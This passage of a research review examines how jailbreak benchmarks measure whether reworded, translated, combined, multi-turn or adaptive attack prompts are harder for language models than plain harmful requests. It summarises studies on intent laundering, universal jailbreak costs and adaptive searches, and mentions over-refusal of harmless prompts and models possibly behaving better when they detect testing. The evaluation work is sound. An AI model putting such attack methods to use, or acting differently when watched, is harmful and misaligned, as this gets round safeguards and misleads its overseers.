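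However, the total can't decrease as testers add forms, because each form gives the model another chance to fail. A fair comparison would also give the plain prompt five attempts. Zhou and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. DeepSeek's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but neither model gave a harmful response to a request it had first handled safely. The new failures for these two models (9.2% and 6.2%) are therefore unlikely to come from random variation.

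This check doesn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures, or normal use, in which models usually run with some randomness. *Position* (2025) lists using only greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most likely next token, as a common flaw of safety evaluations. With more randomness, repeating the plain prompt would probably expose some new failures too, and the variants might add fewer beyond those.

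Rewording also made the models less consistent on harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same process to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of them were answered in plain form but refused in at least one other form. Rewording therefore seems to push models toward refusing as well as toward answering. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different subjects, though, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

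### Weaknesses in the study's controls

The judge found that between 91.9% and 94.1% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts kept their seed's intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. If the indirect questions had lost their intent at random, DeepSeek's harmful-compliance rate would have fallen from 18.9% to about 15.6%, only a quarter of the actual fall. But 65 of the 370 indirect questions lost their intent, more than the 49 that became safe. If those 65 were mainly requests that DeepSeek was willing to answer, the loss of intent could explain the entire reversal.

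Zhou and colleagues removed the drifted prompts and recalculated the share of requests that failed in any form. The share barely changed, so drift didn't create the new failures. Repeating McNemar's test without the drifted prompts would show how much of the reversal is not due to drift.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect questions, so the study fails the seventh check for this form. It had the largest reversal on them of any model. Perhaps it recognises harmful requests more easily in its own phrasing, but it also had the highest plain rate and so the most room to improve, which makes it hard to tell whether the phrasing mattered.

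The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed well with a human annotator on 185 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on harmful answers was 0.92 for English prompts and slightly above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language prompts. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with Claude on 95.2% of a separate sample of 250 responses. One judge flagged 21 of the 250 as harmful and the other flagged 19, but the published figures imply that both flagged only 14 of the same responses. The averages are therefore more reliable than the labels of individual requests, which McNemar's test and the count of new failures depend on.

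Using Claude to judge other companies' models avoids a problem a critic raised about the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic used the previous model, Opus 4.7, for much of the screening and scoring, and checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. The critic is right that this check can't detect a blind spot the two models might share because they come from one family. But the critic didn't identify any score that a shared blind spot distorted, and outside testers repeated some of the evaluations on a smaller scale. In a comparison of variants with seeds, a shared blind spot would change the sign of the gap only if it affected one kind of prompt more than the other, and the fifth check should reveal that.

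The critique also questions the card's construct validity, or whether its tests measure what Anthropic wants to know. When Anthropic suppressed the features in Opus 4.8 that represent being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse. The experiment isn't conclusive, because suppressing a supposedly meaningless pattern reduced the model's remarks about testing by roughly as much. But if models do behave better in tests, a variant that is harder in a benchmark may not be equally hard in ordinary use, and none of the eight checks would detect the difference.

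The 370-request study is also narrow. Three of its four variants rely on machine translation, the only languages are English and Chinese, and all five models are now well behind current ones. On average, three of the five forms exposed 85% of the requests that failed in at least one form, but adding another form, such as a cipher or a role-play template, could lower that figure considerably.

### Prompts chosen because they beat a model

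Zhou and colleagues kept their variants whether or not they worked. Other benchmark makers often generate many prompts and keep the most successful, which can create an extreme bias against the models used in the selection.

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 variants to one model and keeps the 200 that draw harmful answers. The model's safe rate on those 200 responses is 0%. A second model might also give harmful answers to 200 of the 10,000, but to an unrelated 200. It would fail on only about four of the selected variants and score about 98%, even though the two models are equally safe on all 10,000.

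Retesting the selected prompts on the first model would remove the failures due to luck but not the bias, because the prompts that still worked would be those that suit this model's particular weaknesses.

Selection also picks up the judge's mistakes. If the judge in this example wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 safe responses, another 196 prompts enter the set, and nearly half of the supposedly hard prompts have never produced a harmful answer.

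SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark from 2024, contains a clear case of this problem. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, used several attack methods to generate about 240,000 augmented prompts and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe responses from the largest share of their models. All the attack methods had used Llama-2-7B-Chat as their target. The safe rates of the three Llama 2 models were:

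| Model | Plain set | Augmented set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.51% | 18.20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.81% | 65.72% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.21% | 66.24% |

Li and colleagues mark the 7B model's augmented score with an asterisk and advise against using it. The three models are almost equally safe on plain requests, so the 48-point difference between the two smaller ones is probably due in large part to the targeting. The targeting may not explain all of it, since Google's Gemma 2B and 7B differ by 35 points on the same augmented set and neither was a target.

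The plain and augmented scores aren't directly comparable either. Before adding the attacks, Li and colleagues removed the plain questions that their models refused most often. The augmented prompts therefore come from questions the models were already more willing to answer, while the plain score covers the full set. This selection could explain some of the fall from 96.51% to 18.20%.

Researchers studied the same bias in ordinary language tests before jailbreak benchmarks existed. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing tests and removed the questions that were easy for an "adversary" model, repeating this with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions for every model. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, where guessing would score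 about 33%, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, none scored above 45%.

The filtered sets were less useful for comparing models because the rankings changed with the choice of adversary. Models built on the same base model as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. In a safety benchmark, the equivalent would be borderline requests that some people consider harmless, so a filtered set could end up measuring how a model handles disputed cases.

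Li and colleagues advise excluding the target model from the results, which is a necessary minimum. A stricter approach would use one group of models to select the prompts and then score models from other families on them. Testers would also learn whether the prompts are hard for models in general.

### Difficulty and ability in item response theory

Comparing one model's average scores can't show whether a variant is harder for models in general. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker from the same results. In safety research, the prompts are the questions, the models are the test-takers and a safe response counts as a correct answer. A common version of the formula is

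P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability to respond safely, and *b* is the prompt's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, controls how sharply that chance rises as ability increases.

If a seed and its variant have the same discrimination but the variant has higher difficulty, the formula gives every model a lower chance of responding safely to the variant. A reversal could then come only from chance or measurement error. If their discriminations differ, the variant can be harder for some models and easier for others. In one invented example, the seed has *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, and the variant has *a* = 3 and *b* = −1.

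| Model's ability (*θ*) | Safe response to the seed | Safe response to the variant |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 62% | 18% |
| −0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 99.8% |

The variant has the higher difficulty score, but it is much harder only for the weakest model and is easier for the strongest. The MLCommons v1.0 results are similar, with large gaps for the smaller models and reversals for some of the larger ones. A benchmark maker who reported only the difficulty score would still call the variant "hard" for every model.

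Differences in discrimination are common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

Reversals can also occur if models have more than one kind of safety ability, because a variant may depend on a different ability from its seed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained 47% of the variation between models' scores across the benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The first of the three, which they call refusal strictness, covers both HarmBench's plain requests and the literary and bureaucratic rewrites of Galisai and colleagues. Models that refuse more of the plain requests also tend to refuse more of the rewrites, and they refuse harmless requests more often too.

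AdvBench also consists of plain requests, but it unexpectedly fell into a different group with a health benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this group contextual harm. They scored only these two benchmarks by matching text strings, so the grouping may partly reflect the scoring method.

Models that score close to 100% are hard to tell apart by their averages. Item response theory can help by giving more weight to informative prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed a set of human-written adversarial conversations on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. The estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But at the top of that range, a model's estimate depends on very few failures, so a few judge errors could change its rank.

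Spagliardi and colleagues mainly wanted to test models with fewer prompts. They needed only six of AIR-Bench 2024's 5,694 prompts, chosen separately for each model, to reproduce the full ranking closely. AIR-Bench also includes the seed prompts for its variants, so the same results could show whether the dialect versions are any harder than their seeds, by comparing the estimated difficulties across all 82 models.

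The method needs many more models than most jailbreak studies include. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts, and checked those prompts on the other. With the basic method, the prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. With five models, as in the 370-request study, the estimates would be close to useless.

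Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models the researchers tested. Once developers have patched a template, for example, estimates from older models may greatly overstate its difficulty for new ones. Testers therefore have to include new releases and estimate both values again.

### What the MLCommons taxonomy validates

Maple and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model. It came out as version 0.7, between versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, but MLCommons stressed in its announcement that 0.7 was not a benchmark release.

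Maple and colleagues collected attacks from research published between 2015 and 2025 and from practitioners' lists. They drafted a tree of categories, placed each attack in it, and split or merged categories until every attack fitted exactly one category and every category contained at least one real attack. The finished tree has 17 specific mechanisms in four main families: small changes to the wording; encodings and formats; openly manipulative framing, such as role-play; and the combination or reordering of fragments.

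This process checks whether the categories cover the known attacks without overlapping. It should also help testers compare releases, since a score can change because a new release includes more role-play and fewer ciphers. But it doesn't check whether any attack is harder than a plain request. An attack that stopped working years ago can still fit its category. Maple and colleagues gave priority to attacks with published evidence of success, but that evidence comes from other models and judges.

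They also decided not to publish robustness results with version 0.7, because they hadn't measured the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of attack.

Version 1.0 applied the taxonomy to real models but only partly solved this problem. It used 12 attacks, each assigned to one mechanism, so it covered at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms. Maple and colleagues had to leave one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge, whose error rate was still above their target. They plan to publish each model's results by type of attack once they can calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

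## What makes a variant harder

A taxonomy of the attacks in a benchmark doesn't show which ones will stay difficult. Researchers have linked lasting difficulty to four properties: fewer signs of bad intent, unfamiliar wording or combinations of techniques, adaptation to the tested model, and several turns of conversation. Each property makes prompts harder for some models, but all four have exceptions.

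### Fewer signs of bad intent

The plain prompts in well-known lists are often blunter than anything a real attacker would write. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that many of the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench were what they call "triggering cues". Some name a crime outright, and others, such as "without getting caught", reveal the user's purpose. AdvBench is also repetitive, and only 207 of its 520 requests remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

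GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request to imply the harmful purpose without stating it. It replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved the request from the real world to an invented setting. The table shows the average harmful-compliance rates of ten models.

| Source of the requests | Requests | Plain | Rewritten | Augmentation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | +83.7 |
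| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | +68.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | +84.5 |

No model had a reversal on any of the three lists. The smallest gap was 44 points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench. GPT-4o answered none of the plain AdvBench requests and 81% of the rewritten ones.

Golchin and Wetter gave the judge a description of the original harmful purpose and had it rate whether each response served that purpose and would be usable in the real world. They didn't check intent preservation by comparing the rewritten prompts directly with their seeds. Three human experts labelled 100 responses, and the judge agreed with their majority safety label on 90. Even if all ten disagreements were false alarms, correcting them would lower the rates by only about 10 points. However, the judge was the same model that had rewritten the requests, and it scored responses to the plain prompts under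 different instructions.

The reason the rewriting worked is less clear. The researchers always removed the cues and changed the setting together, and an invented setting is itself a familiar kind of jailbreak. To separate the two effects, a tester would need two more versions of each seed, one with only the cues removed and one with only the setting changed.

Anthropic's higher-difficulty prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 were also less explicit, yet they changed the scores of four Claude models by less than 0.4 points. Those models were newer than the Claude models in *Intent Laundering*, and Anthropic's published example is set in the real world. Some of Anthropic's rewrites may also have been less harmful than the original prompts.

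Removing cues should matter only if a model was relying on them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, allows a rough check. Half of its 360 requests openly state a harmful purpose, and the other half state no purpose but ask for technical details with little legitimate use. The researchers sent each plain request ten times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. None of the four models failed on a request that stated a harmful purpose. On the 180 requests without a stated purpose, Claude Fable 5 never failed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on one each, and Grok 4.5 failed on 15. Leaving out the purpose therefore seems to have mattered mainly for Grok, although the two halves ask for different things.

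### New wording and new combinations

Timm and colleagues also tested how well those four models resist new combinations of known techniques. They collected 67 static techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they generally wrote their own versions. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

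The requests covered five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and tested only the promising combinations further.

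| Model | Plain requests that failed in ten attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol performed equally on plain requests, but 46% of the expert's attack combinations worked reliably on Gemini and none did on GPT-5.6 Sol. So known techniques can expose large differences between models that don't show up on plain prompts.

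Combining techniques doesn't always make a prompt harder, however, and adding another one can make it easier. More than 90% of the random combinations failed to become universal jailbreaks, even on Grok. When Timm and colleagues compared combinations with and without a given technique, they found that some techniques had almost no effect and others slightly lowered the success rate. They never used more than one encoding at a time, because a chain of encodings tends to produce text that the model can't read.

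The study doesn't compare single techniques with combinations under the same conditions, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from combining techniques, from the fresh wording, or from the expert leaving out weak techniques. Novelty also wasn't enough against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where none of the 1,500 combinations worked reliably. Timm and colleagues attribute this to the layers of filters and monitors around these models. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before Fable 5 could respond, so the results describe the whole product, not just the model.

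The counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones. If those rates applied to every combination, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of harmful answers, so even a perfect jailbreak would have a measured success rate of only about 67% on average. This may partly explain why the researchers found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5. Such jailbreaks can still be detected, though, since the expert's combinations included ten for the older Grok 4.3.

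### Cost as a measure of difficulty

FAR.AI's main measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. Timm and colleagues spent an average of $58 for each one they found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, they estimate that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

Their fuller estimate of an attacker's costs is roughly

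cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one succeeds × attempts per candidate

Measuring difficulty by the dollar cost of a jailbreak includes the work of finding an attack and confirming that it is reliable, which a success rate leaves out. But the price per attempt depends on what the developer charges. If a company doubled its prices, its model would look twice as hard to jailbreak even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

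The estimated cost of a jailbreak also depends heavily on the definition. For cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per jailbreak. The technical report estimates the cost of finding a first one at $206, after allowing for near-duplicates and a longer check of each candidate, or $954, about 40 times the lowest estimate, if the attacker skips the quick first test. The ranking is much more stable. In all the settings the researchers tried, Grok was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini, and both were cheaper than the other two models.

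The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that grows with the number of failed candidates, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. The estimates exclude the cost of building the tools. FAR.AI's announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject. The technical report requires success in only one subject, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

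### Searches against the tested model

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. A fixed set can show that a model fails on certain prompts, but it provides no information about prompts outside the set. Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that prompt *x* draws a harmful answer. If a search covers the fixed set and other prompts as well, then

highest *h* in the fixed set ≤ highest *h* in the search ≤ highest *h* among all possible prompts

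The search therefore bounds the model's worst behaviour at least as well. It still can't prove that the model is safe, because a better search might find something worse.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences protect against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

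*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) calls its adaptive retests a harder test rather than a correction of the original papers. The earlier results weren't necessarily wrong, since a defence can stop every attack in circulation and still fail against one designed for it.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests on three Claude models. It counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed.

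| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, while the last counts a whole search as one. This exaggerates the difference, but not by enough to explain it. Even if every static success had involved a different request, the static attacks would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco didn't report rates for plain requests, so the study can't show which attacks produced a reversal. But the static success rates are so low that the disguised prompts could be harder than plain ones only if the models almost never failed on plain requests.

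Adaptive attacks usually work better than static ones, but on Fable 5.1 persuasion without any feedback worked almost as well as a search. A larger exception is in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), where a new static attack succeeded 81.6% of the time on average, compared with 23.1% for the best adaptive attack and 20.8% for the best older static one. A search is limited by the prompts it can produce. Some of its usual advantage may also come from writing a new prompt for each request, not from feedback. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of the searches that succeeded did so at the first step.

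Adaptive results are harder to compare across models because each model faces different prompts and sometimes a different attacker. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the rise from 5.02% to 8.75% may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

Opus 4.8 also responded more often than Fable 5 in the persuasion and search tests, to 91.0% of attempts compared with 56.1%. Among attempts that got a response, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5, so most of the difference in its overall success rate came from Fable 5's empty responses. A safety score should still count empty responses as safe. Leaving them out hardly changed the comparison for the persuasion attack, which then succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.7% on Fable 5.

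### Several turns of conversation

Longer conversations give an attacker more chances to adapt, and Claude models did worse in Anthropic's multi-turn tests than on single requests. Cisco compared the two settings on 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
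|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Nova 2 Lite, one of three Amazon models in the test, failed on about a third of the single-turn prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. The multi-turn attacks would seem much harder than the single-turn prompts to a benchmark maker who considered only Gemini, and much easier to one who considered only the Nova models.

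These changes aren't augmentation gaps, because the single-turn prompts were already adversarial and Cisco doesn't describe matching them with the multi-turn attacks by seed. Some of the change may therefore come from differences in the requests. But one set being harder overall wouldn't explain why at least ten of the 15 models did worse in the multi-turn test while all three Nova models did much better.

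Chance can't explain the largest changes either. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Even if each conversation counted as one independent result, the multi-turn rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite would have a margin of error of only about nine points.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits commercially when models look vulnerable in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss. That incentive doesn't account for the Nova results, which run counter to it. Cisco doesn't explain these results, and its pass-or-fail labels can't show whether the Nova models refused more often or lost track of the request.

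### Difficulty as a property of a prompt and a model

A prompt's difficulty depends on the model and even on the model's settings. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in Cisco's test.

Franco's results for individual subjects vary in the same way. In the persuasion and search tests combined, 21.9% of attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded on Opus 4.8, and none did on either Fable model. Attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often, at 45.6%, when the subject was psychological manipulation. Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, although it was the safest model overall.

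Models have some weaknesses that show up under many attacks. Across the ten combinations of subject and model for Gemini and Grok, the success rates of FAR.AI's random and expert attacks were strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93). Benchmark makers can therefore find where a model is weak without trying every attack. But calling a prompt "hard" is meaningful only if they also name the models for which it was harder than its seed.

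### Four ways to summarise the results

A benchmark with many variants per seed has to summarize the results in a few numbers, and how it does so can decide whether a reversal appears. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 seeds to two models in plain form and in four variants. Model A fails on 2 seeds in each of the first three variants and on 30 in the fourth, and those 30 include all the seeds it failed on in the other three. Model B fails on 10 seeds in each variant, with no seed repeated.

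| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-compliance rate on plain prompts | 12% | 5% |
| Average over the four variants | 9% | 10% |
| Worst variant | 30% | 10% |
| Seeds that fail in at least one variant | 30% | 40% |
| Average attempts to first failure, random variant | 11 | 10 |
| Average attempts to first failure, worst variant | 3.3 | 10 |

Augmented prompts were 3 points easier for Model A than plain ones on average, but the worst variant was 18 points harder. Model A looks slightly safer than Model B on average and much less safe against an attacker who knows which variant works best.

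The average over variants is the easiest measure to estimate precisely and track over time, as long as the mix of variants stays the same. But it is also the easiest to distort, because ineffective variants dilute it.

The worst variant is closer to what an attacker with some experience would use, but picking the highest of many noisy rates overstates its true rate. If 20 variants all had a true rate of 10%, a test with 100 independent seeds would typically give the worst one a measured rate of about 16%. Testers can avoid this by using half the seeds to find the worst variant and the other half to measure it.

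Counting the seed prompts that fail in at least one form catches failures that an average hides, but the count also rises with the number of attempts, even without augmentation. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded in the main test, which used one response per request. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once, according to the judge that scored answer quality. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, so judge errors may have raised that figure.

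Cost to first failure accounts for both the success rate and the attacker's effort. It is the most useful of the four measures for comparing a model's protection with an attacker's likely budget, but it depends on assumptions about prices, tools and what the attacker already knows. Counting attempts instead of dollars would at least remove the effect of the developer's prices.

To detect reversals, a benchmark should report both the average and the worst variant, each with its gap from the plain rate. Publishing the result for every seed and variant, without the prompts themselves, would let readers calculate the first three measures and check whether one variant still worked despite a low average.
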